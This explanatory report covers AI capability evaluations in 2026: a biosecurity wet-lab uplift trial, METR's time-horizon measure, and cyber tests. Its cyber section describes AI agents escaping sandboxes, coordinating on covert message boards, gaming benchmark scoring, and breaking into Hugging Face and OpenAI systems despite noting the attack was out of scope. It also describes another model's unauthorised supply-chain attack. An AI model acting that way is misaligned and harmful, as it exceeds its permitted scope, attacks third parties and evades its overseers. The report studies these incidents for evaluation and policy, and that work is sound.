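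The AI group did better on other measures. In keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI raised success at a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

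The transcripts and surveys suggest why models that beat virologists on an exam helped so little. Models often gave wrong answers when participants asked them to analyse genetic sequences or recommend supplies. Although many of the exam's questions rely on images, 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

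### What experts had expected

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a group of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table shows the median forecasts of the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

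| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters also overestimated novices who had only the internet, so part of their error had nothing to do with AI. But they expected AI to roughly double the success rate, and it didn't. METR concludes that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmark results alone. This is some of the best evidence that test scores led knowledgeable people to overrate a dangerous capability, though Parry and colleagues did not ask how much each forecaster had relied on them.

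The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

### Did the exam overstate the risk?

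The argument that the exam overstated the risk rests on the trial's design. The trial directly tested whether AI helps a beginner get further in a laboratory, which the exam could only suggest, and it found no clear improvement in finishing the work. Some of the conditions favored the participants, who had a fully equipped laboratory, the necessary supplies and models without classifiers, and didn't have to hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues had also simplified some tasks, so a complete project would be harder.

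A study of computer-based tasks shows how a high exam score can fail to predict performance elsewhere. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But a novice can get a model's score by copying its answers, and the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the people may have contributed little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

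### Was the trial too small and too old?

The trial cannot rule out a large effect on the main measure. It was planned on the expectation that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Participants also had 156 hours in total, and a determined attacker could spend far longer.

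The age of the models is an even bigger problem. METR notes that four leading models came out while the trial was running. Participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and it is now well behind the best models.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one core task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having planned the task correctly. Only 12 of them completed it, so physical skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%, and incorrect plans accounted for many of the failures. Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that the researchers found in the 2025 advice.

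If all 60 people who got as far as requesting supplies had received correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The estimate is optimistic, because people who planned well may also have been better at the practical work, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. The researchers come from RAND, a research organisation, and SecureBio, which helped to create the exam and so has some interest in showing that it measures something real. Still, the notebooks are good evidence that wrong advice mattered.

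No repeat of the trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis and might now give higher ones.

There also seems to be no randomised trial of how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory, though they might use it much better than novices do. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans for a biological attack when they had AI and 0.37 when they didn't, though none of the plans was fully workable. AI thus substantially improved planning among the people who would need the least help with the practical work.

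The exam probably overstated how much the models of mid-2025 helped beginners in a laboratory. The trial provides much less evidence about the models of late 2026, and almost none about experts. Neither the exam nor the trial has shown that any model enables a novice to make a biological weapon, or ruled this out for current models.

### Acting before proof

Someone who thinks the exam overstated the risk should want better evidence before governments impose burdensome restrictions based on a score. Biologists developing vaccines ask many of the same questions as an attacker would, so unnecessary refusals hinder useful research. Some precautions would still be worthwhile, however. A 0.2% chance of an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage has an expected cost of $2 billion. AI safeguards could prevent only part of that, because the forecast includes laboratory accidents and attacks without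 AI, but preventing even a small part would justify spending a lot on filtering.

Anyone who thinks the trial was too small and its models too old would consider it a mistake to wait for a conclusive result. A team of four took more than a year to set up and run the trial, according to METR, and companies have since replaced the models it tested. Someone who worked on the trial, writing for METR, proposes running new trials about twice a year and having safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed. Money is not the main obstacle, although the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology exam.

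In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. Only 11% had used Claude Opus 4, so the result is weak evidence about the stricter safeguards Anthropic applied to that model.

METR's proposal depends on companies being able to correct problems that trials reveal. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can tighten the filters the day after a trial reveals a problem. It cannot do that with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model released in November 2026 that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but people who download such models can remove their safeguards. Being unable to rule out a risk is therefore a stronger reason to delay releasing an open-weight model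 than a closed one.

Companies and governments could also decide in advance which trial results would lead them to tighten or relax their safeguards. The forecasters indicated that if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without, their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

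## Measuring AI by how long a task takes people

Exam scores don't measure autonomy. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete, is the best-known attempt to measure it with a single number. It still compares AI with people, but uses the time they take to do a task instead of their exam marks. In April 2026, Timothy B. Lee called METR's chart of time horizons the "most famous chart in AI" in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, though he thought it might soon be obsolete.

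### From timings to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick which of four files is a shell script, a list of commands for a computer. Another task, which takes about an hour, is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, with a target of 30 times its original speed.

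METR measured how long the tasks take by timing professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the length is two hours. METR used its own estimates for 21 tasks that had no human timings.

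AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task, and t is the task's length in human time. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The values of h and β are fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is exactly 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

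Suppose an invented agent has these success rates:

| Time the task takes a person | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

With base-2 logarithms, which count doublings, the curve fits these figures if h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6. At the 80% time horizon, σ(x) is 0.8, so x is about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the task has to be about five times shorter than h, or 12 minutes. The same agent therefore has a time horizon of an hour or 12 minutes, depending on whether the 50% or 80% success rate is used. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one.

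The curve would put this agent's 99% horizon at about 18 seconds, but that number would be worthless. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors wrote that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones (METR, 2026). If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect agent would score 98% and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. This limitation matters because some work is only worth giving to an AI that succeeds at least 98% of the time.

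### From two seconds to a working week

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and its o3 model, from April 2025, reached 110 minutes. Over that period, the leading models' horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continued.

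Progress then sped up. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. On the larger set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The first four rows below come from that update, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
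|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought that was much too low, though she did not take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. She reported that the set had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Estimating the 50% point requires many tasks that the model usually fails, and METR was running out of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier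 AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The leading models had nearly saturated this test too, little more than a year after METR introduced it.

METR responded on 20 November with an update that includes far longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

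The new tasks make it possible to measure the latest models again, but "about a working week" is a rough figure. The lengths of the added tasks are estimates, and the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 times the bottom. METR also relies on other evidence. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier model, mainly because of information from Anthropic and the model's results on one task, training a small language model quickly.

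### Long chains of action

METR observed in its original announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that AI agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. An exam that asks about each step separately can hide this weakness. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would score 97% on such an exam. On a task with 20 such steps in a row, it would finish only 54% of the time if it never fixed a mistake, and 74% of the time if it noticed and fixed half of them. Long tasks therefore reward recovering from mistakes much more than exams do.

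The failed attempts show that models had improved at this. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1. Twelve of GPT-4's failures involved repeating an action that wasn't working, compared with two of o1's. Giving up too early had become the most common problem, accounting for half of o1's failures. o1 succeeded at more tasks than GPT-4, so its failures were on harder ones.

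Human time has some support as a measure of how difficult tasks are for AI, even though using it resembles human projection. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with school mathematics, human difficulty explained almost none of the variation in ChatGPT's results. In METR's original data, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success. Much of the difference between these findings probably comes from the range of tasks. School questions all take minutes at most, while METR's tasks run from a second to 30 hours, and a 30-hour project is very likely harder for an AI than picking out a file.

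Within a narrower range, the time a task takes people can be nearly useless for predicting how difficult it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They treat this as a question of construct validity and don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

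*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions tasks that don't fit the pattern of AI doing worse on tasks that take people longer. AI fails at some simple spatial puzzles that people solve in a moment, and it can quickly do some things that would take a person an extremely long time.

### Outside the test suite

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that can check the answer, both of which real work often lacks. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the agent is working, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Performance had improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, which is some reassurance about the trend. But passing an automatic check is a low standard. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers would reject many of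 the code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark.

The November update included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same month, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). These results come from the strongest public models, so the weakness is not limited to 2025 models.

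The time horizon also varies greatly between fields. METR found that it was similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of three to seven and a half minutes for using a computer by sight. One of the paper's main authors puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Published figures can also differ widely for a single model. The UK AI Security Institute estimates GPT-6 Astra's horizon for mathematics at 30 minutes when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. The test behind that figure has almost nothing in common with the one behind the working-week figure except the unit.

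A task's length also doesn't show how much harm the task could do. Speeding up a trading program and breaking into a hospital's network might both take a skilled person eight hours. Like an exam score, a time horizon doesn't show whether a model would help with the break-in if asked or take improper shortcuts on the legitimate job. It measures one factor in risk, the ability to keep working without help, and only in the kinds of work that METR's tasks cover.

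### Too few long tasks

The most common criticism is that the headline figures depend on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fell within the range that mattered for the leading models of the time, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon significantly. Most were cybersecurity challenges and machine learning tasks, which AI companies deliberately train their models on. The post argues that gains on tasks the companies focus on may not carry over to others, though it doesn't accuse them of trying to raise their results on the chart.

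METR accepts much of this. In January it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. In METR's list of limitations, the writer said he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But he defended the growth rate, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change it.

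An outside check supports this defence. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the timings could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check does not cover the possibility, noted by its pseudonymous author, that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. That would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

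### Whose hours?

METR times people who have never seen the project. On a small set of real problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio applied to a 40-hour task, someone who already knew the code would need about two to eight hours. METR says people should picture a new employee or a freelancer doing the work. That is a fair reading of the figure, but few headline writers specify that "a week of human work" means a week for someone new to the project.

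In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He compares extrapolated METR figures with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

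This is the most serious evidence against applying the chart to ordinary work, but the ratios need careful interpretation. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's general index of benchmark results into time horizons, so he compared the companies' data with a projection, not with METR's measurements. If the companies counted the time their own staff would need, the difference between insiders and newcomers alone could account for a factor of 5 or more. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible for anyone to fulfil. But the gap is more than thirtyfold, so much of it could still be due to the messiness of ordinary work.

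METR's treatment of people's failures has the opposite effect and makes AI look weaker. In the original data, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks. METR ignores the failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Readers who learn that an agent fails half the time at its time horizon probably assume that the professionals nearly always succeeded.

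One critic's post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, compares the models' success rates with people's at each task length, instead of with a fixed 50%. The horizon is then the length at which the AI's success rate falls below the human one. If the two rates fall almost equally steeply as tasks get longer, that length is extremely large or doesn't exist. The figure in the title, about 845,000 years, shouldn't be used for planning, but it came from the same kind of data as METR's estimate of about five hours.

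### Hours of difficulty, not hours of work

According to METR, a time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take a 12-hour horizon to mean that the AI can work alone for 12 hours. METR says agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Working without a break for 12 hours on a thousand separate one-hour problems also doesn't give an agent a long time horizon, because METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

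The 50% is an average across tasks of about that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon it originally estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could hand over the first group with some confidence, but would need more than the time horizon to identify those tasks.

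Longer horizons are even harder to interpret. A three-year horizon could mean that the AI can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone for three years. METR's author raises this question and says it has no right answer, because the original tasks involve no conversation with a human.

### In headlines and campaigns

According to Nguyen and Fithian, The New York Times has called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared its trend to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a computer chip. They add that METR's chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders. They offer this as background to a statistical paper and do not measure the influence. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Philip Fox calls the chart a key reference for the International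 AI Safety Report. The report's 2026 edition used the 80% horizon in its statement to officials that AI could reliably do half-hour coding tasks.

Reporters have covered the November update better than they covered GPT-4's bar exam result. Faisal's headline and Newsroom America's both contrast the week of human work with the failure at judgment, though Faisal's doesn't mention software or the 50% success rate. Both articles also wrongly state that the original chart showed a doubling about every four months, instead of every seven. Four months is close to the rate since 2023 on METR's later set of tasks.

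*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a polling organisation's report on a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, cites the trend as evidence that AI is advancing quickly. Its overview states that the length of tasks AI can complete autonomously has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. The overview doesn't mention that "complete" means succeeding half the time or that the tasks are mostly software tasks. When asked to choose, 78% of respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards for advanced AI and 8% preferred no regulation.

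These omissions would be serious if the institute had quoted a time horizon in hours, but they matter less for a growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 80% success (204 days) as at 50% (207 days), and METR has since found similar trends in other fields. The institute chose the most robust part of METR's work, and a doubling time of seven months was by then a cautious figure. The wording could still mislead readers into thinking that AI reliably completes these tasks in any subject. The survey asked voters about regulation, not the statistic, so it doesn't show whether the statistic persuades anyone.

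### Does it repeat the exam's problem?

In public use, time horizons partly share the problem with exam scores. "A week's worth of human work" is as easy to misread as "top 10% of test takers", because both phrases lead people to credit the AI with the rest of a person's abilities. Hours may be even more misleading than a percentile, since everyone knows what a colleague can do in a week. The time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on METR's choice of tasks and people, though giving it in hours makes it sound like a physical measurement.

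Task length is still a clearly better measure of risk than an exam score. The agent has to act, notice what went wrong and try again, which is much closer to autonomy than answering questions. METR also publishes the success rate and margin of error with each estimate, while OpenAI gave GPT-4's bar exam percentile without a source. The growth rate has held up in several reanalyses, and it bears directly on how quickly governments may need to act.

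The figure in hours overstates how well a model can do the untidy work inside a company, but it can understate how well a model does on tasks with an exact goal. Cotra points out that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. The results were imperfect, but each program would take a person weeks or months to write, far beyond the agents' measured horizons.

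A legislator who wanted to regulate models with a time horizon of one working day would have to specify the tasks, the people timed on them and the success rate. Without those details, the same model could have a time horizon well above one working day on METR's tasks and under 15 minutes on the work its developer gives it.

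## Cyber capability in 2026: test scores, demonstrations and incidents

Hacking is probably the dangerous AI capability with the most varied public evidence. AI agents have competed in contests made for people, attacked simulated company networks and, in the summer of 2026, broken into real companies. The break-ins depended on the agents' behavior as well as their skill, while a contest rank reflects only skill.

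### Rankings in hacking contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, organisers set up computer systems with weaknesses and hide a piece of data, the flag, in each one. Teams score points by retrieving flags.

The top-5% placing in the International AI Safety Report's press release depends on who else competed, as does GPT-4's bar exam percentile. Suppose 900 beginner teams and 100 professional teams enter a contest. An agent that beats all the beginners and half the professionals places in the top 5%, but it is only average among professionals. With another 900 beginner teams in the contest, the same agent would place in the top 3%.

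The organisers also choose the targets and give everyone permission to attack them, so a high rank can't show whether an agent would avoid attacking other systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses similar challenges but sorts them into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert, and reports how many each model solves rather than ranking models against human teams. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it. PPC Land reported that the European Commission had to reach an agreement with the company to get access.

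AISI points out that expert-level challenges test skills in isolation. A real attack can involve dozens of steps on many machines and take skilled people days or weeks.

### Simulated company networks

AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test longer attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

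Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the first success on Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to luck. Both versions had the same name, so a score quoted for "Mythos Preview" is ambiguous unless the version is specified.

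OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. If so, a developer could produce a model that is good at hacking without trying to.

The two ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the models for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion in April to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker had already got into.

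AISI made its next range, Zero Energy, much harder. It spent five months on the project, built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and did not deliberately leave a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency, reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

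| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The success rates also don't show that the newer of the two Astra models took little more than a third of the time the older one did. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

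AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could do with the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The models still found routes that nobody had planted, which makes this a much stronger demonstration than the one in April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it a rapid advance.

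AISI also said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached its "Critical" capability threshold. OpenAI says a model reaches this threshold if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second, though it is a single simulated network.

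*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of those rated elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the easy, medium and hard challenges. Sol did no better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, so the difficulty labels were a poor guide to what it could do.

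### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. It had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access.

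The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins its timeline on 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service. Agents first got onto the internet on 26 May. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the managers handling an outage of the service in early July did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed its tests.

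On 8 July, agents created new message boards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main one, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They used login details that people had left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. By 12 July they had administrator-level control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They then broke into part of OpenAI's own research network.

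Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without identifying whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July.

Accounts of the agents' motive have changed. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that most seemed to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. Agents had discovered within hours how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them as well. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

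METR's investigation had limits. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, focused on one week in July, and used AI agents that were often unreliable to read much of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report notes it. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or confirm the company's account.

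### Why a test of skill could not have shown this

In its April tests, AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and some of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was "potentially outside intended scope" but continued.

The clearest evidence that a model's conduct is separate from its skill comes from an evaluation OpenAI created afterwards, which measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT normally uses could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. Those additions are unlikely to have made the model a hundred times worse at hacking, so a model that stayed within its task would have scored about the same on an exam as one that didn't.

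The agents also behaved worst in a situation that exams avoid. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An exam writer would remove an impossible question as faulty, but here the important result was what the agents did instead of giving up.

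The agents also influenced one another through their messages, which testing each agent alone would have missed. One agent stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical".

The attack still required skill. The GPT-4 agents that ARC tested in 2023 could not have sustained one like it. But the skill needed is easy to misjudge. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack and later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Greenblatt (2026), one of the METR report's investigators, estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity and an unreleased model for most of the rest. Sol's failure at Zero Energy would still be poor evidence that it could not help break into a real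 company.

Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most of the summer's cases, the models used basic means such as exposed passwords, according to Martin (2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

AISI also had an incident on 28 July, when its monitoring detected data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted, without authorisation, a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. AISI had given the model open internet access and switched off the developer's filters so that the test would reflect what a capable attacker could do.

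Evaluators can test conduct, but they need different tests. In September, AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The simulations measure how often a model misbehaves in particular circumstances, and that rate has no obvious human percentile.

### The reasons governments gave

The table lists the year's main events in order, with the reason officials gave for each government action.

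| Date in 2026 | Event | Officials' stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access | Company decision |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on testing advanced AI | National security risks |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Possible use by foreign military intelligence |
| 1 July | Both models become available again | Unclear |
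| 8–13 July | OpenAI's agents communicate and attack Hugging Face | No government action |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | Specific cause unclear |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | The Hugging Face incident |
| 1 December | AISI publishes the Zero Energy results, and the NCSC calls for a response | The demonstration itself |

The June order created a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before their release to trusted partners. Trump had postponed signing a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). PPC Land, a news outlet, links the order to concern about Mythos since April. That is plausible given the order's focus on cybersecurity,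 but the order could have had other causes.

The order also requires agencies to develop classified benchmarks of cyber ability and use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The National Security Agency administers the benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Because they are classified, outsiders cannot check whether they resemble contest questions or full attacks. The benchmarks also may not detect an agent that attacks systems without permission, since their stated purpose is to assess capability.

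The order said that nothing in its section on the framework authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that used the department's existing export-control powers to require a licence before any foreign person could receive the company's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

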